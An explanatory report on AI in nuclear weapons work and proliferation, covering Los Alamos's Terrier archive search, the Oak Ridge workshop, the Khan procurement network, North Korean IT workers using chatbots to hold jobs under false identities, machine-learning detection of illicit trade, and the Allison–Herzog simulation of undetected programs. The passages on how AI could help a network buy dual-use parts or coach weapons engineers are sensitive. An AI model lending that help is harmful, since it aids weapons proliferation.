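Los Alamos National Laboratory now uses AI to make its old records easier to find. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an edition of the laboratory's national security magazine, describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million classified documents. Its developers began by interviewing weapons experts and mapping how the main concepts in the experts' work are related. They estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the collection by hand. Early text-recognition software misread many of the typed and handwritten pages, so the team scanned them again with better tools. Language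 models then summarized the documents and picked out keywords for experts to review.

Terrier responds to a researcher's question with results from the relevant documents instead of composing a general answer. This makes guessing less dangerous, because the researcher can read the source. Searching does not help when no source was ever written, as with Fogbank's hidden feature. The size of the searchable collection also does not show how often Terrier finds the right document or how much time it saves.

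Terrier will be more useful for some subjects than others because American plants kept very different records. Whether a model can help with an old process depends heavily on what clerks and engineers chose to keep decades ago. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in the American stockpile between 1952 and 1989. The boxes contain data, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings, and Los Alamos staff still use them.

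Recording what retiring staff know is harder than scanning what they wrote. In *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, Buffett (2013) concluded that neither the working environment nor the data system at the Livermore laboratory encouraged people to record tacit knowledge or pass it on. She recommended both a system for capturing this knowledge and close working groups that mix generations. She thought the civil nuclear industry had taken the problem more seriously. The IAEA held its first technical meeting on preserving power plant knowledge in 2004, and a 2007 conference on the subject attracted more than 100 papers from 40 countries.

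A model could interview retirees at greater length than busy colleagues can, and press them when an answer is vague. Retirees could not have described the feature of Fogbank that nobody had noticed, but one of them might have remembered which batches went wrong and when, and that could have helped engineers find it.

Los Alamos still relies mainly on people of different generations working together. In fiscal year 2025, 1,037 graduate students and 1,279 undergraduates worked there, so a young physicist who gets a doubtful answer from a chatbot can often ask someone nearby.

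### OpenAI's models on a classified network

The weapons laboratories also use general-purpose models. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the files of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to passages from Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Staff installed the model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August Venado was on a classified network, where it serves researchers from all of NNSA's laboratories.

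One early use of OpenAI's models at Los Alamos was research into how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. The Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement also reports hundreds of applications of the models across the national laboratories, from energy to the design of new materials. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI promises to review carefully which nuclear security uses it will support, with advice from its researchers who hold security clearances.

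Demand at Los Alamos was immediate, and one staff member told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Skilled people seldom rely on a tool that wastes their time, so this is some evidence that the model is useful. But the demand does not show how much better or faster their work has become, and heavy use did not predict success in the Active Site trial.

Experiments at Los Alamos can also take years to prepare. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory carried out a test with mock weapon components that staff had begun preparing in 2017. It was only the 84th such test at that facility. In September 2025, another facility took rapid sequences of images of plutonium for the first time since 2007, in a series that one of its lead scientists had worked on since 2016. A model may help scientists choose better experiments and analyze the results better, but staff still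 have to build the equipment and wait for their turn to use the facility.

These slow experiments are also one of the laboratory's greatest advantages. Scientists use the results to check the computer programs that predict how weapons behave, and they can check an AI model's suggestions the same way.

### Fourteen teams at Oak Ridge

Specialists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee published a more detailed account of what language models can do in civil nuclear research, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a workshop on May 1, 2025, where fourteen teams spent the day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in fission and fusion energy.

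The models were best at planning and at summarizing research. One team gave ChatGPT its brainstorming notes and within hours had a concept paper on AI control of fusion reactors, which included a division of the work among the team's four members. Another obtained a complete program of experiments for advanced reactors, with a budget, though the program lacked technical detail. A third used AI-generated code and measurements of sound and strain to predict how materials degrade. The predictions accounted for at least 90 percent of the variation in the data but still needed extensive checking.

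Results were worse when a task required exact or unusual knowledge. Models supplied some wrong values and faulty citations, and missed important corrosion studies behind paywalls. When a team looked for new materials for fusion reactors, the model ranked five known candidates and proposed nothing truly new. No team ended the day with code ready for regular use. The team studying how to raise an existing reactor's output got a good outline of the necessary simulations, but the model could not write working instructions for the export-controlled software that runs them.

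The workshop does not measure uplift, because nobody did the same tasks without AI. The teams also largely judged their own results, and a day is too short to find out whether a plan would work. The models of late 2026 would probably avoid some of the failures, because they write much better code than those of May 2025.

According to Almeldein and colleagues, the most significant limitation was that the models could not use the laboratory's own data or restricted software. Better models alone would not remove this limitation, but Los Alamos has partly addressed it by putting a model on its classified network.

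### Targets for faster reactors

The US Department of Energy expects much larger gains than anyone at the workshop demonstrated. Its Genesis Mission, a $5 billion program to speed up research with AI, aims to make reactor projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. CounterPunch's *AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion article critical of the AI industry, quotes these targets from a department report. The targets cover design, licensing, manufacturing, construction and operation, with people supervising the AI at each stage. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported in July that the two weapons laboratories would lead 13 of the program's projects, in areas such as fusion and nuclear fuel.

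| Work | Target or plan | What users have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor design, licensing and construction | At least twice as fast | Outlines and research plans at Oak Ridge, without working simulation inputs |
| Reactor operation and maintenance | Costs cut by more than half | Promising predictions of material wear at Oak Ridge, which still need checking |
| Digitizing weapons records | One new scanner to do the work of 8 to 10 ordinary ones | 36 hours of labor saved on six boxes in a Los Alamos pilot |
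| Searching weapons records | More collections in Terrier | More than two million documents now searchable |

Doubling the speed of a reactor project would require faster physical work as well as faster paperwork. Suppose a reactor takes ten years, with four for design and licensing and six for construction and testing. Even if AI did the first four years' work in a day, the project would still take six years, and doubling the speed means finishing in five.

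The Fogbank plant shows which delays AI might reduce. Its contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate instruments. A planning model could have corrected that estimate by comparing it with similar projects, but the training and calibration would have taken just as long. Late in the project, NNSA imposed stricter safety requirements, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. A licensing tool could have found the conflicting rules before construction began, but NNSA would still have had to decide which to apply. A quick decision could have saved more time than faster drafting.

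### What a new program would lack

A new program could fairly easily copy Los Alamos by installing an open-weight model on its own computers and giving it access to every document it has. But it would have few documents worth searching and no results from earlier weapon tests. At Oak Ridge, models performed poorly with software that specialists in the same building used every day. A new program would have to write or acquire its own versions of that software, then find a way to check their predictions.

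A new program would have some advantages. It could keep digital records from the start, whereas Los Alamos is still scanning decades of paper. Terrier's developers had to limit users to the files their clearances allow, but a small program could let one model read everything if its leaders were willing to risk a leak. Good records would help the program repeat successes and avoid past mistakes, but only after it had done the work once.

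Experts and working plants would be harder to replace. When Fogbank failed, NNSA could assign its design laboratories and factories to the problem, and it had enough equipment to make repeated batches. Its engineers also knew what the finished material should be like, because Y-12 had made it before and it had worked in nuclear tests. A new program following an AI model's advice on an unfamiliar material might have no good sample to compare with its first batch and no staff who had ever seen one.

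## The Khan network: AI in illicit procurement and in its detection

A nuclear weapons program that cannot make its own equipment has to buy it, often from countries that forbid the sale. Many of these purchases are dual-use goods, which have both industrial and weapons uses. Buying them secretly takes specific skills, some of which AI could supply. AI can also help governments find such purchases in trade records. The network that A. Q. Khan ran until 2003 shows which skills mattered and how investigators uncovered it.

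### The people in the network

In the 1970s and 1980s, Khan found suppliers for Pakistan's centrifuge program, and he later used the same contacts to sell the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a retrospective from the British defense institute RUSI, the network was new in offering everything from enrichment equipment to a weapon design for profit. Much of its stock came second-hand from Pakistan's program.

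Khan's deputy was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai. Iran Watch's *Abdul Qadeer Khan* describes him as the network's chief financial officer and says his computer company served as a front. *The Pakistan Network*, a Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder, says Tahir also arranged the shipment that the authorities later seized.

Europeans supplied much of the engineering. *Rogues' gallery* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2006) lists Friedrich Tinner, president of a Swiss vacuum technology firm; Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer accused of seeking supplies in South Africa for a Libyan machine shop; and Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with Khan. Tinner's son Urs managed the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper.

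Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges required about a million parts. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* (2004) reports that inspectors identified roughly half a dozen key workshops and that the network had chosen each for the component it could make. Somebody therefore had to know what each workshop could do and whether its parts were good enough. The parts often weren't good enough, and RUSI says some goods were so poor that Khan had to send replacements.

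Customers who received bad parts and suppliers who weren't paid could not sue, so the network relied heavily on personal ties. Khan called Tahir "son", and Tahir called him "pa". These ties did not ensure fair prices. Former CIA director George Tenet recalled confronting the Libyans with an estimate that Khan had charged them $100 million, and they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

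### The seizure of October 2003

American intelligence had followed Khan since the late 1990s and had a source inside the network, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*. The American television series *Frontline World* reports that the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory and that satellites tracked a shipment from there to Dubai. The goods continued toward Libya on the German-owned ship *BBC China*.

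On October 4, 2003, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts. Officials kept the seizure secret at first but used it in their talks with Libya, because it let them show how much they knew without exposing their sources. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found a system designed to run 1,000 centrifuges.

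Khan confessed on Pakistani television early in 2004. Laufer (2005) cautions in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that the full extent of Khan's dealings remains unknown. FFI (2007), the Norwegian defense research institute, concluded that the case showed how easily such a network could get around export controls. The United Nations responded to the case by requiring all member states to adopt their own export controls.

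The seized cargo was the factory's fourth shipment. Officials could name the right containers because they had informants and had followed the cargo. A search of trade records might have pointed them toward the factory sooner, but they had already known about Khan for years.

### What AI could do for such a network

AI could do much of the office work, but it could not have made the million parts. A model can write business letters in any major language, compare technical documents and explain what a component is for. It could also take over part of the engineers' advisory role, although Khan's European partners also brought business contacts and, in some cases, their own workshops.

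Tahir would be harder to replace because he handled money, owned companies and could vouch for one member of the network to another. A supplier who risks prison wants to know who will pay him and who might talk, and he can learn little about either from a well-written message. Better forgeries could make suppliers more suspicious of strangers.

AI might have protected the network by reducing the number of people who could inform on it, since informants helped bring it down. But the network would still have needed people to run the factory, carry the goods and receive the payments.

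AI might have helped Khan's customers most. His network was much better at delivering machines than at passing on the skill to use them, as Libya found. A future supplier state could offer an AI coach that draws on its own engineers' records, which public models were not trained on. RUSI considers North Korea a possible successor to Khan because it has working nuclear plants and has exported nuclear technology before, including a reactor to Syria. Such sales would probably need approval from the country's leadership, so a freelance salesman like Khan would have less room to operate.

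### North Korean workers with borrowed skills

North Korea already uses AI in another scheme to evade sanctions. Thousands of state-controlled workers use false identities to seek remote technical jobs at Western companies, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The state takes an estimated 85 to 90 percent of their earnings and spends some of it on nuclear weapons.

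In 2025, AI developers began to describe how these workers used models. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reported in February that the company had banned accounts, and OpenAI (2025) reported more bans in June. The company could not determine the users' nationality, but their behavior matched what others had attributed to North Korea. Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) says they used ChatGPT to write cover letters, complete coding assignments and recruit Americans to keep company laptops at home for them.

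Anthropic (2025) went further in August, reporting that North Korean workers using its Claude models appeared unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without help, yet held jobs at large companies. Building the visible parts of websites and apps accounted for 61 percent of their activity, other programming for 29 percent and interview preparation for 10 percent. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already having a job. North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic concluded that AI had effectively removed this limit.

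That conclusion may go too far. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude but not what they could have done without it, and skilled programmers also give routine work to models. But some of the example questions in its report are very basic, such as how to use Outlook. The evidence that employers were satisfied came from public reporting, not from a test of the workers' output.

The scheme grew. Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrated companies in 12 months, a 220 percent increase, and attributed most of the workers' success to automation. Part of the increase could reflect better detection.

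People still run the scheme. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that attackers used AI mostly to produce text, code and images, while people chose the aims and targets. Attackers had begun experimenting with AI agents, but Microsoft had not seen them do so on a large scale. In October 2026 the FBI reported that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews or host laptops. They also pass whole jobs to freelancers in South Asia and West Africa for a fraction of the salary.

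The workers shared their pay with freelancers, which they would have had little reason to do if AI had fully replaced skilled labor. The FBI says they hire helpers to avoid detection and to hold more jobs at once. As models made the technical work easier, the main constraint seems to have shifted toward credible identities, people in the right country and someone's time to manage each job.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier predicted that such users would soon run models on their own computers, where AI companies can't watch them (*Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, 2025). The public record may therefore understate how widely the scheme uses AI.

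### Why code is easier to replace than equipment

The workers show that a sanctioned state can replace some scarce training with AI, but they have advantages that a weapons program lacks. Programming, like customer support, gives a model plenty of recorded work to learn from and quick feedback on mistakes. The employer also says what to build, reviews the result and often supplies the laptop, while a team building its first centrifuge has to do all of this itself.

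The finished product is also different. A model can write the code an employer wants, and the worker can deliver it over the internet. A machine tool is a physical object, so even with an accurate description, a buyer still has to find one of a limited number of manufacturers, get the machine across a border and keep it running.

Failure has much worse consequences when the product is physical. A worker whose application fails can send another the same day. But when officials seize a shipment, the buyer loses money and perhaps years of work, and investigators gain evidence against everyone who handled it. AI makes it easier to try repeatedly, which helps someone applying for hundreds of jobs far more than someone trying to buy one rare machine.

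Money connects the two activities. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the workers earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year for its weapons programs. Income may therefore be the best-documented help that AI has given a nuclear weapons program so far. Such income matters most to a state that, unlike Libya, is short of foreign currency.

### From trade records to suspects

Investigators start with the records that trade leaves behind. Customs declarations list the type of goods, their value and their destination. Shipping documents list the sender and receiver, company registries may list the companies' owners, and financial records can show who paid. These records differ in language, format and reliability, so analysts have to combine and clean them before searching them.

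Controlled goods are hard to find in customs records. Nelson, in *Machine learning for detection of trade in strategic goods*, explains that customs codes exist to set tariffs and almost never include the technical specifications that determine whether an item needs an export license. One code can cover both a controlled component and many harmless products. Exporters also choose the code themselves, and some choose the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. In 2018, only 2.7 percent of American exports by value left under a government license.

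*Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot in which two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, tried other methods using public and commercial trade records. C4ADS alone held more than 800 million such records from ten providers.

The pilot first tried to match names in trade records to the lists that American and Japanese authorities publish of companies involved in illicit procurement. The same company can appear in the records under many spellings, so the analysts trained a model that also used details such as addresses, goods and trading partners. It found up to twice as many shipments by known companies as an ordinary name search and saved about 200 hours of work.

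Analysts use other methods to look for companies that are not yet on any list. In an earlier study of Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 known companies, identified their foreign suppliers and found 3,080 other Pakistani customers of those suppliers. The US Commerce Department added at least six of them to its list of restricted companies during the research. Sharing a supplier with a known company is weak evidence by itself, because a large manufacturer has many honest customers.

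The pilot's most advanced tool was an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The analysts trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a weapons program. When they gave it all the shipments, it reconstructed familiar kinds of trade accurately but unfamiliar kinds badly. They used the size of the error as an anomaly score, and specialists examined shipments whose scores resembled those of known illicit ones.

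| Method | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known companies | 6,179 new shipments | 46 flagged, 2 of them wrongly |
| Tracing shared suppliers in Pakistan | About 36,000 shipments | 3,080 companies, at least 6 later on the US list |
| Anomaly scores | 4.3 million rows of trade data | 50 leads, at least 4 companies later on the US list |

The first result, which looks by far the best, comes from an easier task. The model searched for companies that governments had already identified, and "wrongly" means it matched the wrong company. Analysts checked all 46 shipments in about an hour. One vessel carried several of them, and within two days of its arrival they had investigated its other cargo and sent out a report.

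Anomaly scores can flag companies that the other methods miss. One company that the autoencoder flagged had no recorded trade with any known company, so a search through shared suppliers would not have found it. The United States later acted against two of the flagged company's foreign suppliers.

The American list is only a rough test of these tools. Some of the other 46 leads may have been innocent companies, and others guilty ones that officials had not yet acted against. Nobody knows how many illicit shipments the tools missed, so the pilot cannot show what share they catch. In Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the report had identified "certain limited cases" in which machine learning is useful.

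Nelson proposes a different source of training data, the records of licensed exports. A model could learn what lawful shipments of a controlled item look like and then flag similar shipments that have no license. This should work well for catching companies that don't know the rules, but it may work less well for catching smugglers, whose shipments might not resemble lawful ones.

*Development of Nuclear Industry Information Gathering and Analysis System* (Lee, 2023) describes a South Korean project to prevent accidental violations by finding nuclear suppliers that may not know they need a license, so that officials can contact them before they export anything. A separate system collects lists of people and companies that exporters should not sell to.

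Environmental regulators face a similar problem. In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports*, Bin Ramli (2025) used unsupervised learning to rank suspicious trade in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The tool detected a surge of very large trades in early 2021 that coincided with a new American law. This is a useful check on the method, but a market-wide surge is much easier to detect than a few crates of machine parts.

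### Predicting which countries are at risk

In *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, Lee, Lim and Yim (2026) found that public trade statistics help predict a country's proliferation risk. The most informative customs categories included signaling explosives, pumps, steel products, and nuclear reactors and their parts. Most of these are ordinary industrial goods, so the pattern could partly reflect a country's general level of industry.

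*Investigation of a data-driven hybrid machine learning model for nuclear proliferation risk* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.99 for its model on data from 148 countries between 1939 and 2012. Given one random case that came before a proliferation event and one that did not, the model scores the first higher 99 percent of the time. But its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events the model caught, was only 0.65. A model with both shares at 65 percent would have that score.

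The two scores differ so much because proliferation is rare. Years without proliferation are so numerous that a model can rank nearly all of them correctly and still raise many false alarms. The model's correct warnings came 1.14 years early on average. That might be enough time for diplomats or inspectors to respond, but it is short compared with the decade or more that most recent programs took.

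### Eighteen real cases among 10,000 alerts

The same problem is worse for individual shipments. Suppose that 20 of 1,000,000 shipments are illicit, and that a tool flags 90 percent of illicit shipments and 1 percent of lawful ones. It will flag 18 illicit shipments and about 10,000 lawful ones. Only about one alert in 557 will be for an illicit shipment, even though the tool classifies 99 percent of all shipments correctly.

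| The tool | Illicit shipments flagged | Lawful shipments flagged | Alerts for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 18 | About 10,000 | 557 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 20 | About 10,000 | 501 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | About 1,000 | 57 |
| Catches 45%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | About 10,000 | 1,112 |

Catching every illicit shipment would barely reduce the investigators' work per case, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would reduce it by about 90 percent. If smugglers used AI to make their shipments look more ordinary, investigators could have almost as many alerts to check but find half as many real cases (last row).

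At the pilot's pace of 46 alerts an hour, one analyst could review all 10,018 alerts in under six weeks. But the pilot's analysts were mostly confirming names. Checking an unknown company may require searching registries, ownership records and past trade. If each check took a day, the alerts would keep about 45 analysts busy for a year.

If a quick review before the full investigation dismissed 95 percent of the false alerts and kept 90 percent of the real ones, about 500 false alerts and 16 real ones would remain, which two or three analysts could investigate in a year. The language models of late 2026 could do much of this review, because they can read company records in many languages and summarize what looks odd. In practice the review would probably dismiss fewer false alerts, since a lawful shipment that looks strange to one model may well look strange to another.

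Good intelligence narrows the search further. If officials suspect one country and screen only the 10,000 shipments going there, which include 15 of the 20 illicit ones, the original tool will produce about 113 alerts. Of these, 13 or 14 will be real, or about one in eight. The search will miss the five illicit shipments going elsewhere.

Smugglers also have to succeed repeatedly. If a detection tool has a 45 percent chance of catching each shipment, a network that sends four has a 91 percent chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.55⁴). This assumes that the chance of catching each shipment is independent of the others. If all four look alike, a tool that misses one will probably miss the rest.

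False alarms also harm people. The FBI warns that strict screening for North Korean workers carries an unusually high risk of hurting legitimate employees and applicants. It recommends combining many weak signs before acting, because no single sign is reliable. Export investigators should be just as careful. A wrongly accused company can lose customers, and a delayed shipment may contain parts for a hospital.

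### Data access and enforcement

Physical purchases give investigators an advantage. An illicit buyer can use AI to write better paperwork, but the manufacturer, the shipping company and the port keep their own records. Investigators with all these records need to find only one serious contradiction, and AI lets them compare the records much faster.

They seldom have all of them. The pilot relied on records that only some governments publish, and Arterburn and colleagues warn that governments may restrict access in future. They still suggest that evasion may one day become impossible, which seems too optimistic while a buyer can trade through countries that share little information.

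In 2010 the IAEA's leadership called for inspections that use all relevant information. The agency has since widened its use of public sources and begun applying machine learning to remote monitoring, but Arterburn and colleagues say that limited resources and bureaucracy hold it back. Allison and Herzog add that promising detection software may sit unused for years because of validation rules, commercial secrecy or governments' concerns about sovereignty. They observe that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, as it did after Khan's network was exposed.

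Better detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Britain knew about many of Iraq's purchases in the 1980s and let them continue. The CIA watched Khan for years before the seizure at Taranto. Waiting can be sensible because an early arrest may warn the rest of a network, but customers keep receiving goods while officials wait.

AI might help illicit buyers most by reducing the number of suspicious imports they need. Iran received centrifuge drawings and samples from Khan's network in the late 1980s and has since developed at least ten models of its own. RUSI notes that more information is now public and more manufacturers can make high-end dual-use parts. If AI coaching helped a program's engineers make more components domestically, investigators would have fewer shipments to find, though the program would still have to import some materials and machines.

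## A simulation in which AI replaces expertise and programs go undetected

If AI lets a program buy less abroad and employ fewer specialists, outsiders will have fewer chances to notice it. Allison and Herzog modeled this danger mathematically in a September 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis*, which is the most developed public argument that AI could favor secret nuclear weapons programs. In their most dangerous scenario, they expect 1.44 undetected attempts to build a bomb within ten years.

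### The case for machine expertise

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because producing it usually requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Work on the weapon itself can fit in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make both kinds of work easier to hide. Language models trained on scientific papers, technical manuals and simulation data might guide inexperienced staff through work on the weapon and advise on enrichment plants and reactors. With 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools, a program could make more of its own parts in less conspicuous buildings. Simulations could replace some tests that outsiders might notice.

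They also expect a political effect. Some governments may have ruled out a bomb mainly because it was too difficult, and they might reconsider if AI could supply the missing specialists.

There is little evidence that AI can replace these specialists. Allison and Herzog concede that AI expertise is often narrow and less reliable than that of human researchers. To support their claim about enrichment and reactors, they cite the one-day Oak Ridge workshop on civil nuclear research, where no team finished with code ready for regular use. On tacit knowledge, they cite Budding's philosophical argument. AI has improved quickly since they wrote, which supports their general expectation about its scientific ability, but nobody has measured how much of a weapons program's staff it could replace.

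### The dispute with Montgomery

Montgomery doubts that AI will change much, because states struggle to absorb new technology and other governments react to it. He expects these reactions to keep returning the contest between proliferators and their opponents to roughly where it started.

Montgomery's main evidence is the Khan network, which he chose because it seems to be the case where imported technology should have helped most. Khan had stolen plans for a centrifuge that its European designers had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up its own simpler design to use them. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, while simpler home-grown designs took two on average. Libya and Iran had the same difficulties. Because the network's customers needed the same parts,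 intelligence agencies also learned what to look for. North Korea made centrifuges, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation, which fits his earlier work on foreign assistance.

Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's cases involve hardware. They add that most states already have people who use commercial AI, which improves quickly and can pass on know-how that shipments of equipment leave out. The objection is fair because an AI model can answer questions about a drawing, while Khan's customers often had nobody to ask. Montgomery also says little about AI as an adviser to engineers. His passage on AI mostly covers detection, where he finds promise but mixed results, and fake images and disinformation that could hide a program.

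But skilled users solve only part of the problem. Montgomery points out that a program organized around one way of producing fissile material may struggle to switch to another. An AI model could recommend the switch, but managers would still have to reassign people, rebuild plants and abandon work they had defended.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly governments can react. Montgomery expects governments to tighten controls if a dangerous new route to a bomb appears, as they did after Iraq's program and Khan's network were discovered. Allison and Herzog agree that detection has improved after crises, but fear that AI will now advance too fast for governments to catch up. They use their simulation to explore what would happen if it does.

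### How the simulation works

The simulation compares two scores over ten years, starting in 2025. P(t) represents how well the technology available in year t lets a state build and hide a program, and D(t) represents how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find one. Allison and Herzog call the gap between them, P(t) − D(t), the Relative Advantage Index. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units and do not come from measurements. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a common view that detection is currently well ahead.

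P follows an S-curve, growing quickly at first and then leveling off below 120, because even excellent advice can't remove physical limits on producing material. D rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection in bursts.

In the simulation, states begin an average of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. Allison and Herzog get this rate by giving each of about ten technologically advanced states a 0.5 percent chance of starting a program each year. As a check, they count four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began earlier, gives about 0.06 a year. But this check counts only detected programs, so the true rate could be higher.

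The gap determines the chance of detecting an attempt:

q(t) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × [P(t) − D(t)]))

q is close to 100 percent when D is far ahead and falls toward 10 percent when P is far ahead. It never falls below 10 percent because even a well-hidden program might be discovered.

The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, R(10), is the attempt rate times the chance of escaping detection, added up over the whole period:

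R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × [1 − q(t)] dt

The chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R(10)).

### The slow case

In the slowest scenario, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and P grows at the pace of technologies such as 3D printing:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

D stays at 50 until year 3, then rises to 55, and rises again to 59 in year 7.

| Year | P | D | Gap | Chance of detecting an attempt |
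|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 71% |
| 7 | 60 | 59 | +1 | 46% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

P passes D when 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55. Rearranging gives e^(−0.23t) ≈ 0.236, so t is about 6.3 years.

A simple calculation approximates the result. Before P passes D, almost every attempt is detected. Afterward, about 90 percent go undetected, so at 0.05 attempts a year there are 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts a year. P is ahead for the last 3.7 years, which gives an expected total of 3.7 × 0.045, or about 0.17, the figure that Allison and Herzog report. That corresponds to a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

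The slow case assumes that AI stops improving at a level the leading models of late 2026 have already passed. It could still be realistic for P as a whole, because P also depends on machinery, materials and the ability to hide them.

### Faster AI and better detection

The two faster scenarios take their growth rates from computing. In one, P initially doubles about every 25 months, roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In the other, it doubles every seven months, as some AI capabilities were doing in 2025. Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" in detection, which raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. The table gives their results and the crossing times that follow from their formulas.

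| Initial doubling time of P | P passes D after | Undetected attempts in ten years | With better detection, P passes D after | Undetected attempts with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 10.3 years | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

Better detection barely reduces the risk in the fastest case because it delays the point at which P passes D by only about four months. In the slow case it cuts the risk by about 98 percent, but partly because the simulation stops at ten years, about four months before P would pass D. Over 15 years with no further upgrades, the same investment would cut the risk by slightly less than half.

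The attempt rate has stayed constant so far, but states might be more tempted to try if they expect to escape detection. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, in which a state builds up its abilities under cover of a lawful civilian program, and hiding, in which it secretly pursues a weapon. A large gap in P's favor could lead hedgers to hide.

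They therefore let the attempt rate rise with the gap, up to four times its starting level. This makes no real difference in the slow case, but undetected attempts rise from 0.26 to 0.36 in the middle case and from 0.40 to 1.44 in the fastest. The 1.44 figure implies a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

Better detection reduces the figure from 1.44 to 0.90. It helps more here than it did with a constant attempt rate because fewer states make an attempt when the gap is smaller. After the third upgrade, P is about 38 points ahead, compared with more than 60 under ordinary detection. Allison and Herzog still consider the remaining risk unacceptable. They conclude that if AI advances this fast, governments would gain more from restricting it, for example by controlling access to model files, or from reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

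### How much the inputs decide

With 0.05 attempts a year and a detection floor of 10 percent, the simulation can produce at most 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 undetected attempts in ten years. The fastest case reaches 0.40 because P passes D after about a year and stays ahead, so the figure mostly reflects the assumed attempt rate and floor. The opportunity scenario's higher attempt rate raises the maximum to 1.8 and accounts for most of the increase to 1.44 undetected attempts. Allison and Herzog say they based that scenario's settings on plausibility rather than precedent.

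The starting scores also matter, since starting D at 56 instead of 50 cuts the slow case by about a third. Allison and Herzog say their results are stable if the initial gap changes by 20 percent, which is true of the fastest case but not the slow one.

The simulation also starts with too high a chance of detection. The steepness of the detection curve was chosen to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions of nuclear material, but at the initial gap of −30 the formula gives more than 99.99 percent. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret program before 1991, so near-certain detection is hard to believe. This assumption makes the present look safer than it is and exaggerates how much difference AI would make.

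The most doubtful input is the growth of P in the fastest case, from 20 to about 105 in three years. This implies that the ability to build and hide an entire weapons program would improve about as fast as AI performance on computer tasks. Enrichment plants could not improve that quickly, even though AI advice could. The limit of 120 caps P but does little to slow its growth in the early years, when a real program would be waiting for buildings and machines.

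### Errors in the formulas

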